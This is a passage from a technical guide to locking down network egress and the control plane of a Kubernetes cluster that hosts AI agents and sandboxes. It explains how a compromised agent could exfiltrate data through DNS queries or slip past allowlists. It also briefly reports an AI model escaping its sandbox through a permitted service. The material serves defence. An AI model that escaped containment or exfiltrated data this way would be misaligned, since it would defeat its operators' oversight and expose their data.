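This allows queries for any name. Cilium's *Locking Down External Access with DNS-Based Policies* uses this pattern in its examples, so many clusters probably do too. The pattern is convenient because it lets Cilium learn addresses without blocking any lookups.

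An intruder in the agent can therefore hide data in DNS lookups, as a script in a sandbox with DNS access could. Each query can carry about 140 bytes, enough for a typical access key. A list of 10,000 customers at 100 bytes each takes about 7,100 queries, or six minutes at 20 queries per second. The attacker can also send instructions back in the answers. The rule that allows connections only to Bedrock doesn't prevent this, because the agent never connects to the attacker's server.

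In the example cluster, only the gateway calls Bedrock, so the tighter rule belongs there:

```yaml
apiVersion: cilium.io/v2
kind: CiliumNetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: gateway-to-bedrock
  namespace: gateway
spec:
  endpointSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: gateway}
  egress:
  - toEndpoints:
    - matchLabels:
        "k8s:k8s-app": kube-dns
        "k8s:io.kubernetes.pod.namespace": kube-system
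    toPorts:
    - ports:
      - {protocol: ANY, port: "53"}
      rules:
        dns:
        - matchName: bedrock-runtime.us-west-2.amazonaws.com
        - matchPattern: "*.agents.svc.cluster.local"
        - matchPattern: "*.inference.svc.cluster.local"
        - matchPattern: "*.tools.svc.cluster.local"
  - toFQDNs:
    - matchName: bedrock-runtime.us-west-2.amazonaws.com
    toPorts:
    - ports:
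      - {port: "443", protocol: TCP}
```

The gateway can now look up one outside name and the services in three namespaces. Internal lookups don't leave the cluster because the cluster's DNS server answers them. Agents need to look up only the gateway's internal name.

Cilium ignores a list of names if another rule allows the same traffic without one. The earlier `gateway` and `agent-runtime` policies allow all traffic to the DNS server on port 53, so the administrator has to delete the DNS rules from those policies for these lists to take effect. Leaving out the lists entirely is an easier mistake to notice. Microsoft's *Set up FQDN filtering feature for Container Network Security* explains that without a DNS rule containing names, Cilium learns no addresses and blocks the connections the policy should allow.

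A strict list can also break lookups of permitted names. A pod often adds the cluster's suffixes to a name and tries the longer version first, such as `bedrock-runtime.us-west-2.amazonaws.com.gateway.svc.cluster.local`. The proxy refuses that query because the longer name isn't on the list, and programs in images based on Alpine Linux may then stop without trying the original name. The administrator can lower the `ndots` value in the pod's DNS settings so that it tries the original name first, or configure Cilium to answer that the longer name doesn't exist.

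### Shared addresses, wildcards and expired records

Content delivery networks serve many websites from the same addresses, so a policy that allows one site also allows the others at its address. In an example from Google Cloud's *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies*, a rule for `compute.googleapis.com`, which manages virtual machines, also lets the pod contact other Google Cloud services. These include file storage, where an attacker may have an account.

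Cilium's *Layer 4 Policies* describes a partial remedy. When a program starts a TLS connection, it normally sends the site's name so that a shared server can choose the right certificate. A Cilium rule with `serverNames` rejects the connection if that name isn't on the rule's list. This works for ordinary programs, but a hostile one could send an approved name and then request a different site inside the encrypted connection. Some content networks refuse such requests, but the administrator can't rely on all of them to.

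Wildcards create a similar problem even if every service has its own address. The pattern `*.amazonaws.com` covers much of Amazon's cloud, including storage that anyone can rent. AWS recommends exact names such as `s3.us-west-2.amazonaws.com`. Even this name gives access to many customers' storage in the region, so the pod's cloud permissions and the storage service's settings still matter.

Wildcards for internal names can also let a pod reach the internet. *Kubernetes' Default CoreDNS Configuration Is Insecure*, a blog post by datosh, demonstrates this with a Cilium policy that allowed connections to every name under `cluster.local`. The bypass relied on a default setting in CoreDNS, the DNS server in most clusters, and changing the `pods` option from `insecure` to `verified` fixes it. For connections between pods, labels are safer than names. The `gateway-to-bedrock` policy isn't vulnerable,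 because it uses internal patterns only for DNS lookups and allows connections to one exact outside name.

All these policies also depend on correct DNS answers. Cilium's *Threat Model* assumes that the cluster's DNS servers are trustworthy. If an attacker took over the DNS server, they could answer a query for Bedrock with their own machine's address, and Cilium would allow connections to it. Encryption would normally stop the gateway from sending its requests there, but an intruder already inside the gateway could send data to that machine. The DNS rule should name the cluster's DNS pods, because if Cilium also accepted answers from other DNS servers, an intruder could run one and make Cilium allow connections to any address they chose.

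Expired DNS records are more likely to cause outages than to cause break-ins. Suppose the gateway looks up Bedrock's address at noon, gets a record valid for 60 seconds, and reuses the address for ten minutes. On GKE, a new connection at 12:05 fails even though Bedrock is running. Connections opened before the record expired can continue, as they can after an administrator deletes the policy.

### Support on Cilium, AKS, GKE and EKS

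| Platform | What it requires | Does it restrict lookups? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cilium | Its proxy for application traffic, switched on | Yes | 50 addresses per name for each pod by default |
| AKS (Microsoft) | Azure's Cilium-based plugin, Kubernetes 1.29 and a paid add-on | Yes, but `*` alone doesn't work | Possible slowdown above 1,000 requests per second |
| GKE (Google) | Dataplane V2 and a setting | No | 50 addresses per policy and 100 per name |
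| EKS (Amazon) | Auto Mode | Yes | Only on nodes that Auto Mode starts |

Podala Narasimha's comparison of the three clouds is right about AKS but needs correcting on GKE and EKS. Microsoft does warn that pods with domain-name rules may slow down above 1,000 requests per second. A gateway pod serving 1,000 agents that each make one call every 10 seconds handles only 100 requests per second, so few agent platforms should reach that limit.

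The paper reports that GKE caps each name at 50 addresses, but Google Cloud's guide applies that cap to the whole policy and lists a separate quota of 100 addresses per name. Under the guide's limits, a policy that lists five services with 12 addresses each exceeds the cap because it needs 60 addresses. An administrator could probably put some of the names in a second policy.

The paper also describes EKS as unable to filter by name without Cilium or a proxy. This was already out of date when the paper appeared, because AWS's *Amazon EKS introduces enhanced network security policies* (2025) had announced name-based rules ten months earlier, on 15 December. The rules work only on nodes started by EKS Auto Mode, in which Amazon manages the cluster's machines, so the paper's description still holds for other EKS nodes. In a cluster with both kinds of node, the administrator has to make sure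 Kubernetes places the restricted pods on Auto Mode nodes.

GKE has the most serious gap, because its policies don't restrict DNS lookups. A pod allowed to connect to only one site can still send data out through DNS. Blocking this requires a filter at the DNS server or an egress proxy that looks up external names for the pod.

Cilium normally runs its DNS proxy inside the agent on each node, so lookups subject to a DNS policy fail while the agent is down. A standalone version of the proxy is still in alpha. AKS already uses a separate component for this, which can keep answering lookups if the Cilium agent stops.

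The `gateway-to-bedrock` policy needs changes on some platforms. Microsoft lists Kubernetes service names as unsupported in AKS's domain-name filtering, so lookups of internal services need testing there. On EKS the equivalent object is an ApplicationNetworkPolicy, which must not have the same name as a NetworkPolicy in the same namespace. If the names match, EKS accepts both policies but may enforce neither correctly.

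### Sending traffic through an egress proxy

An egress proxy makes outside connections on behalf of pods. With an ordinary forward proxy, a program asks the proxy for a connection to `api.example.com` on port 443. The proxy checks the name, looks up its address and relays the encrypted data. The program doesn't need to look up outside names itself, so the administrator can block those lookups without breaking the program.

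A proxy that doesn't decrypt HTTPS traffic can record which pod contacted which hostname, when, and how much data it sent, but it can't read the full URL or the contents of the request. To read those, a proxy must decrypt the traffic. It does this by presenting the pod with its own certificate for the site and opening a second encrypted connection to the real site. The pod has to trust the private certificate authority that signed the proxy's certificate.

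| | Domain-name policy | Proxy without decryption | Proxy with decryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for the decision | Address learned from DNS | Name the program requests | Name, page address, method and contents |
| Can it separate sites at one address? | No | Usually | Yes |
| What it can log | Lookups and connections | Names, times and amounts of data | Whole requests and replies |
| Can it add credentials to HTTPS requests? | No | No | Yes |
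| Added risk | A false DNS answer can open an address | Pods can attack the proxy | Pods can attack the proxy, which can read their secrets |

Decryption makes the proxy a much more valuable target. Freestyle, which runs sandboxes in virtual machines, warns that a decrypting proxy can read passwords and cookies in plain text. Decryption also breaks some programs because they accept only one particular certificate. Other programs use HTTP/3, which runs over UDP. Freestyle's setup rejects UDP port 443, which makes these programs fall back to TCP, where the proxy can inspect their requests. The example cluster already blocks UDP port 443.

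For most traffic from trusted tool servers, a proxy that only checks hostnames seems enough. Decrypting traffic is more useful for untrusted code that needs a credential or is allowed to access only part of a website.

### Keeping credentials out of the agent

A decrypting proxy can attach credentials that the agent never receives. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes this for the company's sandboxes. Code in a sandbox requests a file from a private repository without sending a token. A small program outside the sandbox intercepts the request, adds the token and forwards it. The program can use a different token for each sandbox and refuse any request that isn't read-only.

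Cloudflare does not intercept HTTPS traffic by default. A developer has to turn interception on and make the container trust a Cloudflare certificate. Alibaba Cloud's *Outbound request header transformation* describes a similar feature, in which the code can put a placeholder in a request and the proxy replaces it with the real credential. This proxy also has to decrypt HTTPS first.

These are hosted services, but the method also works on Kubernetes. Cilium can redirect a pod's outgoing traffic to the Envoy proxy without changing the program. One of Cilium's examples then sends the traffic to a company's forward proxy and adds the login for that proxy. The login is stored in plain text in a cluster object, so Cilium advises administrators to restrict access to that object.

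Adding credentials at the proxy prevents an agent from revealing a token but not from misusing it. A hijacked agent can still delete repositories if the token permits it and the proxy allows delete requests. The proxy should add each credential only for the exact site that needs it, and limit which requests may carry it. A website that repeats request headers in its replies could also reveal the token to the agent.

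In the example cluster, the tool servers already keep credentials away from agents, and they can check each call's arguments more closely than a general proxy. A proxy that adds credentials is more useful for existing programs, such as a coding assistant that expects to contact a code host directly.

### Preventing programs from bypassing the proxy

Many programs use a proxy if an environment variable such as `HTTPS_PROXY` gives its address, but a hostile program can ignore the variable. Network policy has to block every other route out. Suppose the proxy runs in its own namespace, `egress`. This policy limits the `pull-requests` server to it:

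```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: pull-requests
  namespace: tools
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: pull-requests}
  policyTypes: [Egress]
  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: egress}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: egress-proxy}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 3128}
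```

The policy has no DNS rule because the server can use the fixed address of the proxy's service. An ingress policy in `egress` should list the pods that may use the proxy.

The proxy's own egress rule needs just as much care. A proxy that can connect anywhere could let a tool server reach the API server or another tenant's database, despite the policies that forbid it. This rule limits the proxy to public addresses:

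```yaml
  egress:
  - to:
    - ipBlock:
        cidr: 0.0.0.0/0
        except: [169.254.0.0/16, 192.168.0.0/16, 172.16.0.0/12, 10.0.0.0/8]
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 443}
```

The proxy also needs DNS, and the exceptions should include any other ranges that the cluster uses. Some managed clusters have an API server with a public address, which this rule would allow, so the proxy's list of names is still necessary. Where the platform supports domain-name policies, one can replace the broad range so that an intruder who took over the proxy could still reach only the approved services.

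### An example with NGINX and OpenTelemetry

In July 2026, CNCF published an example of a forced proxy built from two common open-source tools. The test ran four programs in one namespace of a single-node Kubernetes cluster: the agent OpenClaw, the model server Ollama, the proxy NGINX, and a collector for OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do.

NGINX received users' requests for the agent and relayed the agent's outgoing requests. Firewall rules dropped all other outgoing traffic. NGINX also produced an OpenTelemetry record of each request, so an operator could match a user's request with the outside calls the agent made for it. After looking at these records, the author restricted the agent to nginx.org and the search engine DuckDuckGo.

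The article acknowledges that the proxy can't determine the agent's intent, and that an agent limited to approved sites can still make wrong or unsafe decisions. It also notes that operators have to secure and monitor the proxy itself. Even with a short list of approved sites, the search engine could expose the agent to a prompt injection, because its results contain text from all over the web.

The test shows that a small team can build such a boundary without buying a special product. It included no attempts to bypass the proxy and no speed measurements, so it is weaker evidence that the boundary would hold. Putting all four programs in one namespace is fine for a demonstration, but on a shared platform the proxy should be in a different zone from the agent it restricts.

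### Private endpoints for hosted models

The main clouds can give a hosted model service a private address inside the customer's own network. Podala Narasimha lists PrivateLink for Amazon Bedrock, Private Endpoint for Azure OpenAI and Private Service Connect for Google's Vertex AI. The address is normally stable, so a standard NetworkPolicy is enough:

```yaml
  egress:
  - to:
    - ipBlock: {cidr: 10.60.4.10/32}
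    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 443}
```

An endpoint often has an address in each of several data centres, and the rule should list them all. The gateway can then call the model without internet access. The rule also avoids two weaknesses of domain-name policies, because the addresses don't belong to a public content network and the rule doesn't depend on DNS records that expire.

An intruder in the gateway could use their own credentials to send records over a private route to their own account at the same provider. On AWS, an endpoint policy can limit which accounts and resources the endpoint serves. On Google Cloud, VPC Service Controls set a perimeter around services such as Vertex AI and limit where data can go, even if the caller has valid credentials.

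The provider still receives every prompt. If an agent puts customer records in its prompts, the records leave the cluster by a permitted route, and address rules cannot block them without also blocking harmless prompts. Contracts can restrict what the provider does with the data, but removing sensitive details before the gateway sends the prompt is safer.

### Access lent by an allowed service

An approved destination can have more network access than the pod that calls it. If sandboxes use a package mirror that can contact the whole internet, an intruder who takes over the mirror from a sandbox gains internet access, even though no policy grants it to the sandboxes. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) states the general principle that an allowlist gives a workload the network access of every destination it can take over.

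The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began when an OpenAI model under internal evaluation got out of its sandbox through a service it was allowed to contact.

One of the four defences GitLab recommends is to limit what the service itself can contact. A mirror for Python packages needs to reach the Python package index and perhaps the site that stores its files. If a domain-name policy allows only those names, an attacker who takes over the mirror can't use it to reach the rest of the internet.

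GitLab also advises operators to close the parts of the service that its clients don't use. A sandbox that downloads packages doesn't need the mirror's administration, configuration or login pages. An ordinary network policy can't block only those pages because they share a port with the downloads. Cilium can limit a port to chosen HTTP methods and paths, such as read requests under `/packages/`, and rejects other requests with an error. If the mirror uses HTTPS, a proxy in front of it must decrypt the traffic before applying the same limit.

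Monitoring is the third defence, and it suits these services because their normal traffic is repetitive. Clients of a package mirror make short connections and small downloads, and most of their requests succeed. GitLab suggests alerts for connections that stay open, large amounts of outgoing data, a series of requests for packages that don't exist, and any attempt to open an administration page. A capable AI agent may find a way through in less than an hour, possibly before anyone can respond to an alert, so the most serious alerts should cut off the sandbox automatically.

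Operators should treat any internal service that an untrusted workload can reach as if it faced the internet. Teams often patch internal services late and give them broad credentials because they assume that only colleagues can connect. In the example cluster, agents can reach the gateway and the DNS server, so both need prompt security updates, narrow permissions and regular testing.

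## Protecting the Kubernetes control plane, platform services and the policies themselves

The API server stores every network policy in the cluster, so an attacker with enough rights there can delete the policies instead of looking for a way around them. In the example cluster, only a few programs need to connect to it:

| Program | Why it needs the API server |
|---|---|
| `k8s-scaler` and `sandbox-manager` | To change copy counts and request sandboxes |
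| DNS server | To find the addresses of services |
| Monitoring | To find the pods whose metrics it collects |
| Controllers, such as the one that creates sandboxes | To watch for requests and create pods |

The kubelet and the network plugin need it too, but they run on the nodes' own network, where pod policies usually don't apply.

Agents, sandboxes and inference servers don't need the API server. They could do little there without permissions, but Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that anyone who can contact the API server gets whatever rights the cluster gives to unauthenticated callers. Default deny already blocks the connection, and a Deny rule in the Admin tier prevents a team from reopening it.

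### Writing a rule for the API server

Pods normally call the API server at a stable service address, such as 10.96.0.1 on port 443. The node then replaces this with the address of an actual API server, perhaps 192.168.10.5 on port 6443. Kubernetes does not define whether a network plugin checks policies before or after such a change.

A namespace selector usually matches neither address. The first belongs to a service, not a pod. According to a Kubernetes proposal on egress rules, the second may belong to a host-network pod, a virtual machine outside the cluster or a separately managed node. The right rule therefore depends on the platform.

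On OpenShift, the plugin sees the translated address, and Red Hat uses a rule that names only the port:

```yaml
  egress:
  - ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 6443}
```

This allows port 6443 on any address, so an intruder in `k8s-scaler` could send data to an outside machine that listens on that port. If the API servers have stable addresses, adding them as `ipBlock` entries should prevent this.

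Cilium has a built-in name for the API server and keeps track of its addresses:

```yaml
apiVersion: cilium.io/v2
kind: CiliumNetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: scaler-to-api
  namespace: tools
spec:
  endpointSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: k8s-scaler}
  egress:
  - toEntities: [kube-apiserver]
    toPorts:
    - ports:
      - {port: "6443", protocol: TCP}
```

The port limit matters on clusters that run their own control plane, because the same machines may also run etcd. Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies* recommends this form over a rule that names the `kubernetes` service. An ordinary `ipBlock` rule fails by default if the API server runs on a cluster node, because address ranges in Cilium rules don't match nodes.

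On a managed cloud cluster, the provider runs the API server. EKS connects it to the customer's network through interfaces in the customer's subnets, so a standard NetworkPolicy can list addresses:

```yaml
  egress:
  - to:
    - ipBlock: {cidr: 172.20.0.1/32}
    - ipBlock: {cidr: 10.50.1.0/28}
    - ipBlock: {cidr: 10.50.2.0/28}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 443}
```

The first entry is the service address, and the others are the subnets that contain the interfaces. Listing both makes the rule work whether the plugin checks traffic before or after address translation. Small subnets that contain nothing else keep the rule narrow, even if AWS replaces an interface.

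Some providers require network policies to allow a much wider range of addresses. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, tells customers that a default-deny policy must allow 100.124.0.0/18, a range of 16,384 addresses, or `kubectl` access and DNS will break. Sandboxes don't need DNS or the API server, so an operator could test whether they work without this rule.

### Other traffic to the control plane and nodes

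Default deny also affects several connections that application developers rarely think about:

| Traffic | Who opens it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Admission webhook calls | API server | An ingress rule for the API server's addresses |
| Health checks | Kubelet on the pod's node | No rule, because Kubernetes always allows them |
| Pod metrics | Monitoring | An egress rule for monitoring and an ingress rule at each target |
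| Kubelet, port 10250 | API server, monitoring | An egress rule for monitoring and a firewall on the nodes |
| etcd, port 2379 | API server, backup tools | No pod rule, but a firewall on etcd's machines |

An admission webhook is a program that the API server calls before it accepts an object. If a network policy blocks the call, the result depends on the webhook's `failurePolicy`. With `Fail`, the default, the API server rejects the object. Broadcom's *Deploying a pod fails with* describes a cluster where nobody could create pods after an administrator applied a deny-all policy. With `Ignore`, the API server waits and then accepts the object unchecked. Elastic documents this for its own webhook, where a request succeeds after about 30 seconds. `Ignore` is more dangerous on an agent platform, because a delay may be the only sign that a security check has stopped working.

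On EKS, the ingress rule for a webhook can use the same subnets as the egress rule above:

```yaml
  ingress:
  - from:
    - ipBlock: {cidr: 10.50.1.0/28}
    - ipBlock: {cidr: 10.50.2.0/28}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 9443}
```

Kubernetes' documentation suggests using `ipBlock` in a standard NetworkPolicy to admit traffic from the cluster's own machines, but this doesn't work in Cilium by default. SUSE's *Hardening the Admission Controller webhooks* makes the broader claim that a standard NetworkPolicy can't admit this traffic, which is too sweeping, and gives rules for Calico and Cilium instead. Labels are less likely to work than `ipBlock`. For example, the database company ClickHouse supplies a policy that admits webhook calls from namespaces labelled `webhook: enabled`, which would probably block an API server outside the cluster because it has no namespace.

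On AKS and GKE, webhook calls reach the pods through a tunnel that hides the API server's address, so Cilium suggests allowing traffic from the whole cluster. This also admits every pod whose own egress rules permit the call. A rule that allows only the pods at the end of the tunnel would be narrower. SUSE's webhooks accept requests from any client by default. Its guide shows how to require a client certificate from the API server, but many hosted clusters don't offer the necessary setting.

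Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends using rules written in CEL instead of webhooks where possible. CEL rules run inside the API server, so they need no network connection. If the example cluster used only CEL rules, its administrators could remove the API server's one entry from the connection table.

Cilium automatically allows health checks and other traffic from a pod's own node. The option `--allow-localhost=policy` turns this off, so an administrator who sets it has to allow the health checks explicitly.

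For metrics, the earlier policies already contain the ingress rules. Monitoring needs this matching egress policy, in addition to its rules for DNS and the API server:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: monitoring
  namespace: operations
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: monitoring}
  policyTypes: [Egress]
  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
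        matchExpressions:
        - {key: zone, operator: In, values: [agents, gateway, inference, tools]}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 9090}
  - to:
    - ipBlock: {cidr: 10.50.16.0/20}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 10250}
```

The last rule covers the nodes, whose kubelets report how much memory and processor time each container uses. On Cilium, the entities `host` and `remote-node` replace the address range.

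The kubelet's port, 10250, also lets an authorised caller run commands in any container on the node. According to the Kubernetes documentation, these commands bypass admission checks and the audit log. Microsoft advises blocking pod traffic to this port and to the older, unprotected port 10255. A network policy can block these ports on other nodes, but Kubernetes exempts traffic between a pod and its own node, so a sandbox may still be able to contact the kubelet there. Operators should therefore turn off port 10255 and make the kubelet reject anonymous callers. The kubelet accepts them by default, although most providers change this.

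Access to etcd is even more dangerous. Any client certificate that etcd trusts normally gives full control of the data, even one issued only for health checks. No pod policy in the example opens port 2379, but host-network pods aren't subject to those policies, so a firewall should limit the port to the API servers and the backup tool. On a managed cluster, the provider is responsible for this.

### The agent platform's controller

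The controller that creates sandboxes needs powerful API permissions. Anyone who can create pods in a namespace can access its secrets and use the permissions of any service account in it. If the controller can create pods across the whole cluster, an intruder who compromises it could start a pod under almost any service account and gain close to full administrator rights.

The controller should therefore have its own namespace and zone. With Agent Sandbox, claims pass through the API server, so no agent or tool server has to call the controller directly. The new zone adds three entries to the connection table:

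- controller to API server
- controller to DNS
- operations to controller, for metrics

The platform now has ten zones, with 24 of the 90 possible connections open. The controller is four steps from the agents, or three if the API server must also call a webhook in the controller. Products whose controllers contact agents directly, as Kagenti's does, need more entries.

The controller's permissions need similar limits. Where the product allows it, the controller should have a role that applies only in `sandboxes` and lets it create and delete pods, services and storage claims. It shouldn't be able to change roles or namespaces. An administrator who uses Agent Sandbox's `Unmanaged` setting to manage the sandboxes' network policies separately can also try removing the controller's permission to write those policies.

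The damage an intruder in the controller could do then depends on what `sandboxes` contains. If the namespace has no valuable secrets and no accounts with rights, the intruder gains little by creating a pod there. Enforcing Kubernetes' Restricted Pod Security Standard, a built-in set of pod rules, also prevents the controller from creating a pod that uses the host network or mounts the node's files.

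### Crossing a boundary with API rights

An attacker with the wrong permission can cross a zone boundary while every packet filter works correctly:

| Permission | How it opens a boundary |
|---|---|
| Write NetworkPolicies | Add a rule that allows the connection |
| Edit namespaces | Change the `zone` label that rules refer to |
| Edit pods | Give a pod a trusted label, such as `app: gateway` |
| Create pods, or objects that create them | Start a pod in a trusted zone |
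| Run commands in pods (`pods/exec`) | Use the connections of an existing pod |
| Read `nodes/proxy` | Run commands in any pod on the node through the kubelet |
| Create service account tokens | Act as a more trusted service |
| Edit admission webhooks | Read new objects, or change their labels |

An administrator might grant a monitoring tool read-only access to `nodes/proxy` without realizing that the kubelet accepts some commands as read requests. Narrower permissions such as `nodes/metrics` are safer.

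An attacker who controls a deployment pipeline that can edit namespaces and write policies could change the label on the `sandboxes` namespace from `zone: sandboxes` to `zone: tools`. The Admin rule that blocks the cloud metadata address would then no longer apply to that namespace. Its default deny would still apply, but the attacker could add a NetworkPolicy that allows the address. Relabelling does not affect rules that select a namespace by `kubernetes.io/metadata.name`.

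This admission rule lets only the group `platform-admins` set, change or remove a namespace's zone:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: protect-zone-label
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
      resources: ["namespaces", "namespaces/status", "namespaces/finalize"]
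  matchConditions:
  - name: not-platform-admins
    expression: "!('platform-admins' in request.userInfo.groups)"
  variables:
  - name: newZone
    expression: >-
      has(object.metadata.labels) && 'zone' in object.metadata.labels
      ? object.metadata.labels['zone'] : ''
  - name: oldZone
    expression: >-
      oldObject != null && has(oldObject.metadata.labels)
      && 'zone' in oldObject.metadata.labels
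      ? oldObject.metadata.labels['zone'] : ''
  validations:
  - expression: "variables.newZone == variables.oldZone"
    message: "Only platform-admins may set or change a zone label."
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: protect-zone-label
spec:
  policyName: protect-zone-label
  validationActions: [Deny]
```

The rule treats a missing label as an empty value and rejects any request that changes the value. It has no effect without the second object, the binding. The `status` and `finalize` entries cover two other ways of updating a namespace that could otherwise be used to set a new label.

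Other users can still create a namespace without a zone, and Admin rules that refer to zones won't cover it. The Baseline deny blocks incoming connections to its pods only until someone writes an allow rule. A mutating policy, which changes objects as they arrive, could add `zone: unassigned`, as Kubernetes' *Explore Validating and Mutating Admission Policies* suggests for default labels. The rule above would then have to accept that value for new namespaces.

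### Protecting the protection rules

A user with enough rights can delete `protect-zone-label`. Ordinary admission rules can't prevent this, because Kubernetes doesn't apply them to changes in admission rules. If it did, a faulty rule could block its own removal.

Version 1.36 introduced an alpha feature that gets around this by letting the API server load admission rules from files on its own disk before it answers any requests (Kubernetes, 2026). Nobody can change these rules through the API, and they can forbid changes to ordinary admission rules. An administrator could move `protect-zone-label` into such a file and add `.static.k8s.io` to the names of the policy and its binding.

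Each API server reads its own files, so a cluster with three API servers needs three identical copies. An API server refuses to start if a file is invalid, but if someone introduces an error while it is running, it keeps using the last valid version. The feature requires access to the API server's configuration, which customers of managed clouds usually lack. They can instead have a deployment tool restore deleted rules automatically, although the cluster lacks their protection until then.

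Network policies are easier to protect because ordinary admission rules apply to them. An item in Red Hat's issue tracker includes a rule that lets only listed administrators delete protected policies. The rule reads the list from a ConfigMap, an object for plain settings, so anyone who can edit that object can add themselves to the list. An attacker can also get around a block on deletion by editing a policy or adding a more permissive one.

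A small platform or security team should own the cluster-wide policies, the zone labels and the admission rules. It should also own the ordinary policies in `agents`, `sandboxes` and the controller's namespace, where one extra allow rule could remove an important boundary. Other teams can write policies for their own applications within the limits of the Admin tier.

If the team keeps these files in a code repository and a pipeline applies them, people can review each change before it takes effect. The pipeline's account then becomes as sensitive as an administrator's. The `pull-requests` tool server's token must not have permission to approve or merge changes to this repository, or a hijacked agent could rewrite its own restrictions.

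### Keeping zones on separate machines

An attacker who escapes from a container to its node can steal the credentials of every pod there. API permissions don't prevent this because, as Certitude's *Kubernetes RBAC Security Pitfalls* points out, they control access to the API, not what happens on the nodes. A zone that runs untrusted code should therefore not share nodes with one that holds powerful credentials.

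The example cluster could use four node pools, groups of machines with the same settings:

| Node pool | What runs there | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandboxes | They run code that nobody has reviewed |
| GPU | Inference servers | They have access to fast network adapters |
| Restricted | Tool servers, operations, the agent platform's controller | They hold the most powerful credentials |
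| General | Agents, gateway, DNS | Untrusted callers or text can reach them |

A taint on the sandbox nodes keeps other pods out, but it doesn't stop Kubernetes from placing a sandbox elsewhere. Each sandbox therefore needs both a toleration for the taint and a node selector:

```yaml
spec:
  nodeSelector:
    node-restriction.kubernetes.io/pool: sandboxes
  tolerations:
  - {key: pool, operator: Equal, value: sandboxes, effect: NoExecute}
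```

The long prefix stops a node from changing this label on itself. Without the prefix, an attacker who controlled one node could relabel it to attract pods from another pool. The taint needs the `NoExecute` effect because a pod can bypass the scheduler, and therefore a `NoSchedule` taint, by naming its node directly.

An admission rule should require these settings in `sandboxes` and reject them elsewhere. It should also reject pods that name a node directly or have a toleration without a key, which matches every taint.

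Even a sandbox pool runs some trusted programs, because the network plugin and log collector usually have a pod on every node. Kubernetes guidance is to run only those the cluster needs and give them few rights. A log collector that can read every secret in the cluster would undo much of the separation the pool provides.

Separate pools cost money because one can sit idle while another is full. A small platform could start with two, one for sandboxes and one for everything else, to separate the code most likely to be hostile from all the valuable credentials.

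### Governing what the API server contacts

The API server also opens connections that an attacker can misuse. Someone who can edit webhook configurations could register an outside address as a webhook for secrets, and the API server would then send that address a copy of each new or changed secret. Pod policies don't apply to this traffic. An attacker might also misuse the API server's proxy feature, which helps administrators reach services in the cluster. Datadog Security Labs' *Unpatchable Vulnerabilities of Kubernetes* (2026) describes a flaw that lets attackers get around the proxy's protections.

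In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon EKS now supports customer-routed control plane egress* (2026) announced a way to control these connections at no extra charge. By default, they leave through a network that Amazon manages. In the new mode, `CUSTOMER_ROUTED`, they leave through the interfaces in the customer's subnets, where the customer's own routes and firewalls apply. AWS's *Configuring control plane egress routing* lists the affected traffic:

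- calls to admission webhooks
- requests to an identity provider that verifies logins
- requests to additional API servers that extend Kubernetes
- calls to kubelets, which stay inside the customer's network

A firewall that allows only approved destinations would block the secret-stealing webhook. The customer can also log the connections, but the logs record addresses and ports rather than contents. A company can require the mode for every new or updated cluster through an organisation-wide rule.

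The mode also lets the API server call a webhook that has only a private address. Identity providers can be private too, but AWS's *Amazon EKS now supports control plane egress through your VPC* notes that they still need a certificate from a public certificate authority.

The main risk is an outage. A missing route or a strict firewall rule can break logins and webhook calls, and webhooks set to `Fail` would then block new objects. A customer can't switch a cluster back to the old mode, so trying the change on a test cluster first is sensible. Amazon's own traffic, including connections to etcd, still uses Amazon's network.

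Google Cloud's *Restrict egress traffic from the API server* describes a simpler control in GKE, the setting `--control-plane-egress=NONE`, which blocks direct connections from the API server to the internet and other outside services. GKE also rejects webhooks that use a URL, and it recreates the admission rule that rejects them if someone deletes it. The setting would suit the example cluster, whose only webhooks run inside it. EKS's mode is better for a company that has to keep some outside destinations open.

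## Introducing the policies and testing that they hold

Applying all of these policies to a running cluster at once would probably cut a connection that nobody had documented. Kubernetes can't preview what a policy will block, because it leaves enforcement to the network plugin. In *Dry Run* (Ramezanpour, 2025), policies that admitted visitors on port 80 and denied everything else took a small web application offline, because the application also had to open connections of its own.

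A safer introduction takes about ten weeks:

1. Record the cluster's connections for five weeks.
2. Compare the recording with the connection table, and settle each difference with the owner of the program concerned.
3. Run the policies for two weeks in a mode that only logs what they would block.
4. Enforce them one zone at a time, a few days apart. After each zone, restart its pods and run the tests, with a rollback ready.

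### Why configuration files are a poor guide

The applications' own configuration files often describe the network incorrectly, so writing the policies from them would be quicker but less reliable. Bufalino and colleagues installed open-source applications one at a time in an empty cluster and compared the ports each one declared with the ports it listened on. They ran each check twice to find ports that change each time the application starts.

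The applications came as charts, which are packages of templates that a tool called Helm turns into Kubernetes files. Of the 287 charts, 259 had at least one fault, and the 634 faults break down as follows:

| Fault | Number | Consequence for network policy |
|---|---|---|
| No active network policies | 241 | Any pod in the cluster can connect |
| Open port that the chart doesn't declare | 188 | Rules written from the chart miss it |
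| Declared port that nothing listens on | 67 | A rule may open a port that an intruder can use |
| Colliding labels | 57 | A policy or service may select the wrong pods |
| Port that changes at every start | 35 | No rule can name it in advance |
| Service that refers to a wrong or undeclared port | 35 | Clients get no answer, or reach a port nobody reviewed |
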